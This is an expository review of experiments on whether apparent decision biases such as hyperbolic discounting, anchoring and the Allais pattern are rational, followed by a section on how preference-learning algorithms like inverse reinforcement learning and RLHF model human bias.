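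Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tedious tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days in advance with choices made just before the work. The preference for putting work off was far stronger when the immediate consequence was certain.

If people prefer immediate rewards because those rewards are certain, the error concerns risk more than time. It is still an error under expected utility theory, which gives no extra weight to certainty. It can also lead people to actually change their minds, because the earlier reward becomes certain when its date arrives.

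### Asking the same people twice

Halevy's 2015 experiment measured how many people actually change their minds. His participants were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia who had to attend weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. They stated how much they would need to receive to wait a week for $100 available immediately, and for $100 due in four weeks. Four weeks later, when the second $100 was available immediately, they answered the second question again. A few students in each class received payments based on these choices, and the rest received payments based on similar choices about $10.

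The answers of 117 students divide as follows:

| Answers on the first day | Kept to the plan | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same patience now and in four weeks | 41 | 25 |
| Different patience now and in four weeks | 15 | 36 |

A one-day test would have missed the 25 students in the top right and wrongly suspected the 15 in the bottom left. Of the 51 students whose patience differed, only 22 were less patient about the present, and the other 29 were more patient. Eight of those 22 kept to their plans, as Sozou's model predicts.

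Of the 61 students who changed their answers, 37 became more impatient, and in a second version of the experiment 22 of 34 did. Neither majority is statistically significant on its own. Combined, 59 of 95 became more impatient, and a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. This is some evidence of a pull toward immediate money, though many students became more patient.

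Some students may have become more impatient because they needed cash. In the first version, 18 of the 37 who became more impatient had chosen an immediate $100 over every delayed offer on at least one of the two days. A student whose bank account is empty in week 4 has relevant information that they lacked in week 0. The field experiment *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2015) concludes that when people are short of cash, neither a one-day test nor a two-day test is enough by itself to identify hyperbolic discounting.

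Work is in one respect a better test of hyperbolic discounting than money. A person can spend a payment months after receiving it, or borrow before it arrives, but feels the effort of a boring task while doing it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, asked participants to divide tasks between two dates, and later let them choose again. The researchers found very little inconsistency in choices about money but considerably more in choices about work, which people tended to postpone when it was about to start.

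Halevy thinks the design may have caused the difference. Participants made their first work decisions in the laboratory and later ones online, and chance determined which decision would count. He notes that when Augenblick and colleagues repeated the study with different groups and removed an imbalance in these chances, the result was significant only at high interest rates, when postponing a task meant doing noticeably more of it. Reddinger's more recent result weakens part of this objection. If uncertainty about which decision will count reduces the temptation to postpone, such experiments may have underestimated inconsistency.

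### The marshmallow test

In an experiment begun by the psychologist Walter Mischel, a child can eat one treat now or have two if she waits for an adult to return. A child who has little reason to trust the adult has little to gain by waiting, though psychologists long regarded the waiting time as a measure of self-control.

Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin tested this in *Rational Snacking* (2013). They first gave 28 children aged three to five an art project. An adult promised to bring better crayons if the child waited, and later made a similar promise about stickers. The adult kept both promises to half of the children, but returned to the others each time with only an apology. The children then took the marshmallow test, which lasted up to 15 minutes. Those with the reliable adult waited 12 minutes on average, compared with 3 minutes for those with the unreliable adult.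 Nine of the 14 children in the reliable group waited the full time, compared with one of the 14 in the unreliable group.

The difference is large for such a small change in the children's experience, and it can't reflect stable differences in self-control because the researchers assigned the children to the two groups at random. It is good evidence that waiting depends on trust, as Sozou's explanation requires. However, two disappointments could also have put the children in a bad mood, which might have made waiting harder regardless of trust. Self-control still mattered, since five of the 14 children with the reliable adult gave in.

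Even giving in after a few minutes can be sensible when a child doesn't know how long the wait will be. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the adult will return within five minutes, and that otherwise it will take half an hour. She has good reason to start waiting, but if the adult isn't back after five minutes, she should expect to wait another 25 and may reasonably stop. Gabaix and Laibson mention work by Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable on reversals of this kind, in which a long wait is a sign that the reward is still far off.

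Some of young children's impatience may also come from difficulty picturing the reward. In a 2014 study that Gabaix and Laibson cite, children and capuchin monkeys became more impatient when a single token stood for several future treats instead of one, but adults, who are used to symbols, did not.

### Shrinking payments without any delay

Valuations can follow a hyperbolic curve even when payment is immediate. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments described indirectly, such as $50 reduced 12 times by 4%. Each immediate payment has a correct value that doesn't depend on a person's attitude to time. In this example, it is $50 × 0.96¹², or about $31.

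Participants' errors followed the same pattern in both tasks. They undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. Their implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points with each additional year for actual delays, and by 4.8 points, or 86% as much, for the shrinking payments. People who put low values on the shrinking payments also tended to put low values on the delayed ones (correlation 0.34).

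Uncertain answers can produce a hyperbolic curve even when a person's true discount rate is constant. Suppose someone discounts future payments by 4% a month but is unsure of the arithmetic, so when asked what a delayed payment is worth today, she moves each answer a quarter of the way from the correct value toward 50% of the payment. For a one-month delay, she says 84.5% instead of 96%. For a seven-year delay, she says 15% instead of 3%. If an economist converts these answers into annual rates, she seems to discount by 87% a year over the short delay and 24% a year over the long one, although her true rate is 39% a year for both.

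Other evidence in the paper supports this explanation. In a separate experiment with 645 people, some participants were sure of their answers and repeated them when asked again. Impatience fell with delay only about a tenth as fast in those decisions as in the others. Participants also discounted more hyperbolically when the experimenters wrote the dates or amounts as arithmetic problems. The choices about delayed money were hypothetical, but answers about real food-delivery vouchers were similarly related to uncertainty.

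These experiments are also a difficulty for Sozou's account. The experimenters told participants to assume that the delayed payments carried no risk, and the curve still appeared. People may not be able to stop distrusting delayed payments just because they are asked to, but distrust can't affect a payment that is reduced on paper and made immediately.

Enke and colleagues allow that some signs of a bias toward the present may not be arithmetic mistakes. When they fitted the usual economic model to the shrinking payments, they found a "present bias" of 15% although the payments involved no delay, so researchers shouldn't infer such a bias from the shape of the curve alone. A safer method is to move both payments into the future by the same amount and see whether people become more patient. Estimates from this method did not grow with participants' uncertainty about their answers. The mistakes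 therefore explain most of the decline in impatience over long delays, but not a special attraction to having something today.

### Paying to remove a temptation

The best way to distinguish a self-control problem from the other explanations is to check whether people want to commit themselves in advance. The Bayesian agent in Sozou's model expects to keep to her plan, and the forecaster in Gabaix and Laibson's model expects to have better information later, so neither would give up an option without being paid to. Someone who knows what both rewards are worth, trusts that they will arrive, and still pays to make the smaller one unavailable must expect to be tempted by it.

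People do sometimes want such restrictions. Strotz's savers put their money in Christmas accounts they couldn't draw on early, and pigeons in a 1972 experiment learned to make a choice that prevented them from switching to a smaller, sooner reward. Halevy lists field studies in which 35% of workers accepted pay schemes that penalized them for doing too little, and 11% of smokers opened savings accounts they would forfeit if they failed to quit. In Augenblick and colleagues' study, participants who postponed more work when it was imminent were also more likely to choose a binding commitment.

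But most people are unwilling to pay much for commitment, and Gabaix and Laibson point out that businesses rarely sell it for its own sake. Personal trainers and apps that block distracting websites are the usual exceptions. Their model predicts this low demand, but the low demand is only weak evidence for the model, because there are other explanations. People who don't foresee their own lapses will see no need for commitment, and even those who foresee them may want to stay flexible in case of an emergency.

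High demand for commitment can also be misleading, because confusion can make people appear to want it. Enke and colleagues cite work on this by Mariana Carrera and coauthors. In their experiment with more than 1,200 gym members, many accepted contracts that penalized them for exercising too little, and about half of those who did also accepted contracts that penalized them for exercising too much. It is hard to see what temptation both contracts could protect them from, and some participants probably agreed without thinking it through.

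The choices of the people who wanted only the first contract are harder to explain without a self-control problem. The same is true of workers who know exactly how tedious a task is, plan to do it today, and then postpone it even though that means doing more tomorrow. Uncertainty about the reward can't explain these choices unless something changed between the plan and the deadline. Dasgupta and Maskin may be right that the urge to switch was useful to a bird waiting for fruit to ripen, but a person who pays to resist that urge has already judged it a mistake.

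## How to test a rational explanation of an apparent bias

A researcher can nearly always find a goal, belief or cost that would make a choice sensible. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a nuisance worth $2 and the chance of rain is 30%. A commuter should take her umbrella if she would pay more than $6.67 to avoid a soaking, and leave it at home if she would pay less. An observer who picks that amount after seeing what she does can make either choice look rational.

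More observations help only if the observer assumes that something stays the same between them. If carrying an umbrella costs a commuter $2, and she takes it when the chance of rain is 30% but leaves it behind at 50%, the second choice implies that a soaking costs her less than $4, which contradicts the first. The contradiction disappears if the observer supposes that she wore an older coat on the second day. The observer also can't separate her beliefs from her values by watching her choices, because a 30% chance of losing $10 and a 60% chance of losing $5 give her the same reason to carry an umbrella.

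### Just-so stories

This objection became prominent in a dispute over Bayesian models of the mind, which treat judgments as the best conclusions a person could draw from prior beliefs and evidence. A modeler specifies the prior, the likelihoods (how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true) and the utility function. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that modelers can adjust all three to fit whatever people do, which makes the models unfalsifiable. They also argue that the models rarely predict behavior better than simpler alternatives.

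Motion perception is a disputed case. Faint moving objects often look slower than they are, and a Bayesian model can explain this by assuming that people expect most things to move slowly and rely on that expectation when the image is poor. Later experiments found that faint objects can look faster than they are if they move quickly. The original model can't produce that result, but a version with different likelihoods can. Bowers and Davis (2012) argue in a reply to their critics that even when a model fits, another set of priors and likelihoods might fit just as well.

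Matt Jones and Bradley Love make a related criticism in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They object to explaining behavior only by what would be optimal, without studying the mental processes that produce it or measuring the environment to which it is supposedly adapted. *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011), a commentary on their article, extends the criticism to any account that declares judgments optimal once the data are known. Chater, Goodman and colleagues respond in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that nobody holds the position Jones and Love attack, and that Bayesian researchers already study mental processes, measure environments and compare rival models.

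Defenders of rational explanations have their best examples in models whose priors come from outside the experiment. In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict totals from partial information, such as how much a film would earn given its takings so far. They took the priors from real records of films, human lifespans and other quantities, so they couldn't adjust the priors to fit people's answers. Most predictions were close to the best possible ones, but people greatly overestimated how long Egyptian pharaohs would reign. Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested whether mistaken beliefs about pharaohs explained this error, rather than assuming it, by asking another group how long a typical reign lasted. That group's exaggerated answers accounted for the error.

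Bowers and Davis are right that the general framework can accommodate almost anything, but a particular model can fail a test if researchers measure its assumptions separately.

### Anchoring and the cost of thinking

The cost of thinking is another quantity that researchers can adjust to excuse an error. *Resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in a 2020 article of that name, tries to prevent this. The researcher first specifies the problem, the mental procedures available to the person and the cost of using each one. The researcher then works out which procedure, h, gives the highest value of:

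expected benefit of the answer from h − expected cost of using h

Only then does the researcher compare the prediction with behavior. If they disagree, the researcher revises the assumptions and has to test them again.

Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues applied this method to anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, participants spun a wheel of fortune and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

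Suppose a person starts from an anchor 100 units away from the best answer she could give, and each step of thinking removes a fifth of the remaining gap. Each unit of error costs her 1 cent and each step costs 3 cents. The first step saves 20 cents and the ninth saves 3.4 cents, but a tenth would save only 2.7 cents, so she should stop after nine steps, about 13 units short. If each step costs 6 cents, she should stop after six, about 26 units short. In both cases, her estimate is biased toward the anchor even though she has used her time as well as possible. If she can't tell how far away the anchor is and always takes the same number of steps, more distant anchors will leave larger errors.

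The conclusion depends on which procedures a person can use. Someone who knows that she usually stops 13% short could increase every adjustment by 15% with almost no effort, which would remove the bias on average. The model therefore depends on the assumption that people don't know how far short they fall or can't make this correction. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence.

Anchoring is well established. In 2014, the first Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated 13 psychological studies with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. All four of its anchoring questions produced effects larger than one standard deviation. In one, some participants learned that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, while others learned that it is less than 6,000 miles away. The second group gave much higher estimates of the distance.

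A replication of this size can establish that the effect exists, but it doesn't test whether the effect is irrational. The information in these questions was true, so participants had reason to use it. Taken literally, "more than 1,500 miles" rules out short distances and should raise an estimate, while "less than 6,000" should lower it. The opposite happened. But people usually mention a limit because it is close to the truth, and a listener who assumes this can reasonably move their estimate toward the number. This explanation doesn't work for a number from a wheel of fortune, at least if participants believe the wheel is random.

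### Changing the costs

If people anchor because they are sensibly saving effort, they should adjust further from the anchor when the penalty for errors is larger, and less far when the penalty for taking time is larger. Lieder and colleagues tested both predictions in two experiments, in which they taught participants about the quantities to be estimated and set separate penalties for errors and time. Both predictions held, whether participants generated the anchor themselves or received it from the experimenters.

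This is better evidence than a model fitted to old data, because the experimenters imposed the costs instead of guessing them. But it doesn't show that people adjusted by the right amount. Someone who always stops far too early may still think a little longer when more money is at stake. To show that behavior is close to optimal, researchers have to predict the size of the change as well as its direction.

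Studies with higher stakes give less support to the idea that people anchor to save effort. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues offered some of their 1,236 students in Nairobi more than a month's income for good answers to problems that included anchoring. The students spent 40% longer on the problems with the highest stakes, but their answers improved very little or not at all. They seem to have tried harder without knowing how to do better. Saving effort can therefore explain anchoring when more thought would help, as it did in Lieder and colleagues' tasks, but not when people have nothing useful to think about.

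If people don't adjust to a new environment, that doesn't always refute a rational explanation of their behavior. They may need time to learn that conditions have changed, or they may be following a habit that worked well elsewhere, even if it is a mistake now.

### Predicting something new

A rational account gains more support from correctly predicting a result that nobody would otherwise have looked for than from fitting existing data. For example, Gabaix and Laibson predict that some events will seem better the further away they are. This prediction could be false even if their model fits every existing measurement of impatience.

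A prediction supports a particular explanation only if rival explanations predict something else. For instance, Costello and Watts found errors in probability estimates that cancel each other out, but cautious guessing explains this pattern as well as faulty memory does.

A successful new prediction supports a model's account of how people reach a judgment, but it does not show that the judgment is rational, because a model can also correctly describe how an error arises.

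### Explaining the argument

If a choice is a slip, people should want to change it once they understand what is wrong with it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), using a problem invented by the economist Maurice Allais. It involves two choices, which the following table describes as lotteries with 100 tickets:

| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
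| 1 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| 2–11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12–100 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | $0 |

Many people choose A over B because A guarantees a million dollars, yet they choose D over C. Together, these choices violate expected utility theory. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

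Savage's independence axiom says that a choice between two gambles shouldn't depend on outcomes they share. Slovic and Tversky gave 29 students an argument for this rule and Allais's argument against it. About three in five had broken the rule before reading the arguments, and slightly more broke it afterwards. Misunderstanding the rule therefore can't fully explain why people break it.

People are less likely to stand by other choices after scrutinizing them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first let participants select general rules they wanted their choices to follow. When a participant's later choices broke one of these rules, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let the participant change either the choices or the rule. Many changed their choices. The evidence on probability matching is mixed, since only some of Koehler and James's matchers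 preferred maximizing once they saw both strategies described.

Someone who changes a choice may be deferring to the experimenter, while someone who keeps it may be stubborn or may not have followed the argument. Slovic and Tversky reduced the risk of deference by presenting both sides. Participants in the two studies also had different tasks. Endorsing a rule in general is easier than giving up a guaranteed million dollars because of it, so the order in which people see the rule and the choice may affect which one they abandon.

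Asking people how confident they are is a poor substitute for explaining the argument to them. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked participants why they had felt less than fully confident about some of their choices. The leading reasons included a possible flaw in the decision 22% of the time for risky choices, compared with 52% for similar choices without risk. In half of the risky cases, people were unsure because they had chosen an option that might turn out badly. The same low confidence rating can therefore reflect doubt about the decision in one task and concern about bad luck in another.

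### Cognitive ability

Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed another test in *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000). If a norm is appropriate, people with greater cognitive ability should follow it more often, because they are more likely to understand the problem and be able to solve it. If they instead reject the supposedly correct answer more often than others do, researchers should question the norm or their own interpretation of the task.

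Among university students, SAT scores correlated at about 0.35 to 0.47 with performance on logical syllogisms, a test of conditional reasoning, statistical problems and the evaluation of arguments. Students who avoided the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem scored 82 points higher on the SAT, on average, than those who committed it. This is evidence against the view that an intelligent reader naturally takes "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". But on some problems about background frequencies, students who gave the textbook Bayesian answer scored no higher on the SAT than those who ignored the frequencies, and sometimes scored lower, which is a reason to re-examine those problems.

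Even with a correlation of 0.47, SAT scores account for only 22% of the variation in performance. Students who do well on the SAT may also pay closer attention, or have more practice at guessing what a tester wants. A resource-rational account also predicts the correlation. People who find calculation easier should do more of it and make fewer errors, while a slower person who takes a shortcut may be making the best use of her abilities. Stanovich and West recognized that limited mental capacity can explain why people violate a correct norm. Their test is therefore better evidence about which answer is right than about whether the people who miss it are irrational.

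### Preferences that may be mistakes

Conversely, researchers have also reclassified apparent preferences as errors. Many economists treat a fear of losses or a fondness for long shots as tastes that governments should respect. Oprea (2024) tested this view in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* by removing the risk from the choices.

The participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box drawn at random. As a "mirror", it paid the total contents of the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who valued the mirror at less than $22.50 was giving up money, whatever their attitude to risk.

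With lotteries, participants showed the *fourfold pattern*: they overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse with losses. They also showed *loss aversion*, giving losses more weight than equal gains. Both patterns are central to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory. But the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong with mirrors, and loss aversion about 80% as strong. For example, a participant who accepts an even chance of losing $10 only if the possible gain is at least $15 seems to fear losses. If she applies the same rule to the mirror, she refuses a set of boxes with a $14 gain, even though it would pay her $2 for certain.

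In the main experiment, 82% of the 184 participants showed these patterns when there was no risk, and 14% showed them only with lotteries. People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from expected value with lotteries (correlation 0.68). Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value, and that governments should not treat them as evidence of what people want.

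### Confused participants

In a comment on Oprea's article, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed his data and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one mistake on comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn wrote on Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

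Confusion alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose three quarters of participants correctly value 10% of $25 at $2.50, and the others pick a random number between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50. The overall average is $5, twice the correct value. For 90% of $25, the average is $20 instead of $22.50. Small shares look overvalued and large ones undervalued, although nobody has a systematic bias. The same people will probably answer carelessly in both tasks, so their errors with lotteries and mirrors will also be correlated. Wu (2025) makes this point about the correlation in a revised abstract posted in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*.

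Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no mistakes on the questions, the average valuation of the mirrors still differed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation with lotteries was about as strong. He also says the questions were meant to teach the rules, not to measure confusion. Participants had to correct each mistake before moving on, and their error rate fell by more than half as they went along.

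Oprea's reply shows that the pattern doesn't come only from people who failed the questions, but it doesn't rule out careless answers. He notes that about 75% of the errors are in the direction prospect theory predicts. Someone who picked numbers at random between $0 and $25 would err in that direction 90% of the time when the correct value is $2.50, and 75% of the time when it is $6.25. Oprea counts low effort as a response to complexity, whereas his critics call it measurement error. The disagreement matters because earlier studies of prospect theory had far fewer incoherent answers, so carelessness can't explain as much of their results.

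### Reminding people that there is no risk

Bernheim and colleagues ran new experiments to find out why people make similar choices in lotteries and in riskless tasks. People might use the same faulty shortcut in both, which would make their lottery choices mistakes too. Or they might misread the riskless task as a lottery and apply their ordinary attitude to risk, in which case the similarity is not evidence of whether that attitude is sensible.

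Participants chose between a fixed amount and either a chance of $30 or the same percentage of $30 for certain. The experimenters set the amounts so that someone who always took the option with the higher average payment would choose the fixed amount half the time. A higher share looks like an aversion to risk:

| Version of the experiment | Fixed amount chosen, with risk | Fixed amount chosen, without risk |
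|---|---|---|
| Participants described the options after making all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| Participants described the options before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Format like Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| Format like Oprea's, with a reminder that no risk was involved | 76% | 53% |

When participants had to describe the options before choosing, they described 12% of the riskless tasks as if they were risky. They chose the fixed amount in 71% of those tasks, compared with 53% of the other riskless tasks. About half of the apparent risk aversion in the riskless tasks thus came from the tasks they misdescribed.

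A reminder could also work by prompting people to calculate, which would make the task less complex. That explanation fits poorly with the mistake rate, which fell only from 31% to 27% in the format like Oprea's. People still often chose the smaller payment, but their mistakes were less skewed toward the fixed amount.

These results seriously weaken the inference from mirrors to lotteries, though they concern a general aversion to small risks and a pattern related to the Allais pattern, rather than the full fourfold pattern. Evidence from simple choices is also divided. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose almost identically with lotteries and mirrors. Data Colada describes one by Wu in which people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but showed no such difference with the corresponding mirrors.

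Bernheim and colleagues found that checking whether people understand the options misses many mistakes even in riskless tasks, where the correct choice is the larger payment. The same check probably misses some errors in risky choices, so their findings do not show that people's lottery choices are right.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show these patterns without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived the theory partly from general principles of perception, which also apply where there is no risk. They wrote in 1979 that the behavior it describes leads to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Oprea's *Reply to Data Colada* likewise says that his article does not reject prospect theory, which has always been a description of behavior. The two sides are closer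 on this point than their papers' titles suggest. A theory can correctly predict that someone will refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $14, whether she refuses because she hates losing or because she misjudges the offer's value.

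## How preference learners build in models of human bias

A *preference learner* is an algorithm that infers what a person wants from her choices, demonstrations or ratings. Its *bias model* specifies how her behavior departs from what would best serve her goals. Programmers often take these models from psychology and economics, along with the bias labels. When someone refuses a favorable bet, a psychologist can leave open whether she hates losing or misjudged the bet's value. A program that places bets for her can't leave this open, because it should refuse the next such bet if she hates losing and accept it if she misjudged.

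### Working backward from behavior

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and an algorithm learns by trial and error to earn a high total. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from someone's behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that this requires an assumption about how a person with a given reward function would act. For example, suppose a commuter takes her umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%, and the nuisance of carrying it costs her the equivalent of $2. A soaking must then cost her at least $6.67 if she weighs the chance of rain correctly, but perhaps as little as $4 if she treats it as 50%.

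Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which was better. One neural network learned a reward function that fitted the answers, and another learned to earn that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a trick whose reward function is hard to write by hand. Developers now train language models in a similar way, with people comparing written answers.

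### The Boltzmann model

Both methods commonly use the *Boltzmann model*, in which people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

With two options, the probability of choosing A over B is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. If A is worth 1 more than B, the person chooses A 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. If A is worth only 0.1 more, a person with a β of 3 chooses A 57% of the time. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength of the model, since people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

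Choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in value. Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time may value A 1 unit more than B and have a β of 1, or value it 0.5 units more and have a β of 2.

The model also treats every mistake as random. That works well enough for a player in the light game who predicts green 70% of the time. With a β of about 2.1, the model reproduces her choices and correctly infers that she prefers a 70% chance of payment to a 30% chance. But it fails if most people make the same mistake. When 80% of participants in the Linda problem rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", any positive β implies that they value the first answer more, so a reward function fitted to those rankings would reward the conjunction fallacy.

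### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, proposed an early alternative that models people's systematic errors. In their example, someone smokes every day but wants to quit. An algorithm could predict this person's behavior very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Their bias model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). A *naive* hyperbolic discounter assumes that she will keep to her present plan, while a *sophisticated* one foresees that she will be tempted to abandon it.

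The setting is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, while the cafe is worth 5 both times. The cafe is better overall, with a total of 10 against 4. It is eight steps away, and the route to it passes one donut shop at six steps. The other donut shop is five steps away.

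With k = 1, the naive planner, Alice, values the cafe at 1.06 from where she starts and the nearest donut at 0.81, so she sets off for the cafe. When she is one step from the second donut shop and three from the cafe, she values the donut at 3.0 and the cafe at only 2.25, so she goes in for a donut. Beth, the sophisticated planner, foresees this and takes a ten-step detour around the donut shop, because the cafe is still worth 0.87 to her by that route.

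Alice's route would be a strange one for someone who simply prefers donuts, since she could have gone to the nearer shop. It also limits how much she can value the cafe. If its total value were below about 7.7, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were above about 13.3, she would have resisted the second one. These limits assume the same k and the same value for donuts, but an algorithm doesn't know either in advance. Evans and colleagues therefore estimate everything together: the person's utilities, beliefs, discount rate, type of planning and randomness. For each combination, the algorithm calculates how likely such a person would be to take the observed route, then applies Bayes' rule:

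P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

A preference learner often infers a range of explanations for the same behavior. If the noodle shop is closed, someone who takes Beth's route may be avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

In one example, a person goes to the donut chain on two of three trips, and on the other takes Beth's long route to the cafe. An algorithm that doesn't model hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as a random mistake. An algorithm that does model it gives a probability of only .59 that she prefers the cafe, though this rises if its prior gives less weight to very random behavior.

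Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's own. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes, and they rated yielding to temptation and avoiding it highest. But these raters had been told that the traveler knew the restaurants, and they had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. When 71 other people wrote their own explanations without this background, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Another 50 people judged the three trips, and 27 of them (54%) inferred a preference for the cafe, a majority that could easily arise by chance.

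These experiments test whether the algorithm interprets behavior as people do, but they can't show whether the interpretation is right, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no preferences beyond those in the model. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

### When the right bias model is not enough

A preference-learning algorithm can be given a person's exact discount function and still fail to infer her preferences. Skalse and Abate illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after exercising is worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance, so a naive planner joins. After joining, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she tends to go home.

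Imagine another woman who enjoys owning a membership, which is worth 1 to her after its cost, and who gets no benefit from exercise, which is worth −1 to her. Like the first woman, she values joining at 1 and exercising at −1. In the Boltzmann version of the naive model, the two women behave identically however long anyone watches them. Yet an adviser who gives delayed benefits full weight should urge the first woman to exercise and tell the second not to bother. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly all environments of the type they study, even with unlimited data. To tell the women apart, an algorithm needs other information, such as what they say about exercise.

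### Rewriting the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested a wider range of biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation to someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ × V(s′)]

In this equation, s is the current situation, s′ is one that may follow, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it after action a. The reward for that step is r, and γ is the discount factor. The value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, averaged over the possible outcomes of the best action. A computer can solve the equation by starting with rough values and applying it repeatedly until they stop changing.

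Changing one part of the equation produces a person with a particular bias:

| Part changed | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Random mistakes, as in the Boltzmann model |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control |
| Size of the reward | Loss aversion and reduced sensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding rewards over time | Concern only for the most intense moment |
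| Discounting or planning distance | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases in 20 small, randomly generated environments. Each person had one of 64 possible reward functions, and an algorithm tried to infer which from up to 30 of the person's actions. The score was the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the algorithm gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. If all 64 start out equally likely, an algorithm that learns nothing scores ln 64, or 4.2. One that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer and only 0.1% on the true one scores 6.9.

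This kind of false confidence was common when the algorithm modeled a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser. In some cases, it would have done better to ignore the person's behavior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The Boltzmann model treats her choice as evidence that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one, and more examples of the same behavior strengthen the mistake.

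An approximate bias model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that used the Boltzmann model. An algorithm that assumed the wrong one of two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and planning only a few steps ahead, also did better.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behavior can reveal more about preferences than rational behavior, if the algorithm models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever she valued, so watching her lowered the log loss of the algorithm's inference by only 0.004. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Watching her lowered the log loss by 0.70, about as much as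 ruling out two of the four reward functions. Random mistakes can also help. If someone always picks the better of two options, her choices show only which one she prefers. If she is a Boltzmann chooser with a known β, how often she picks the worse option also shows how strong her preference is.

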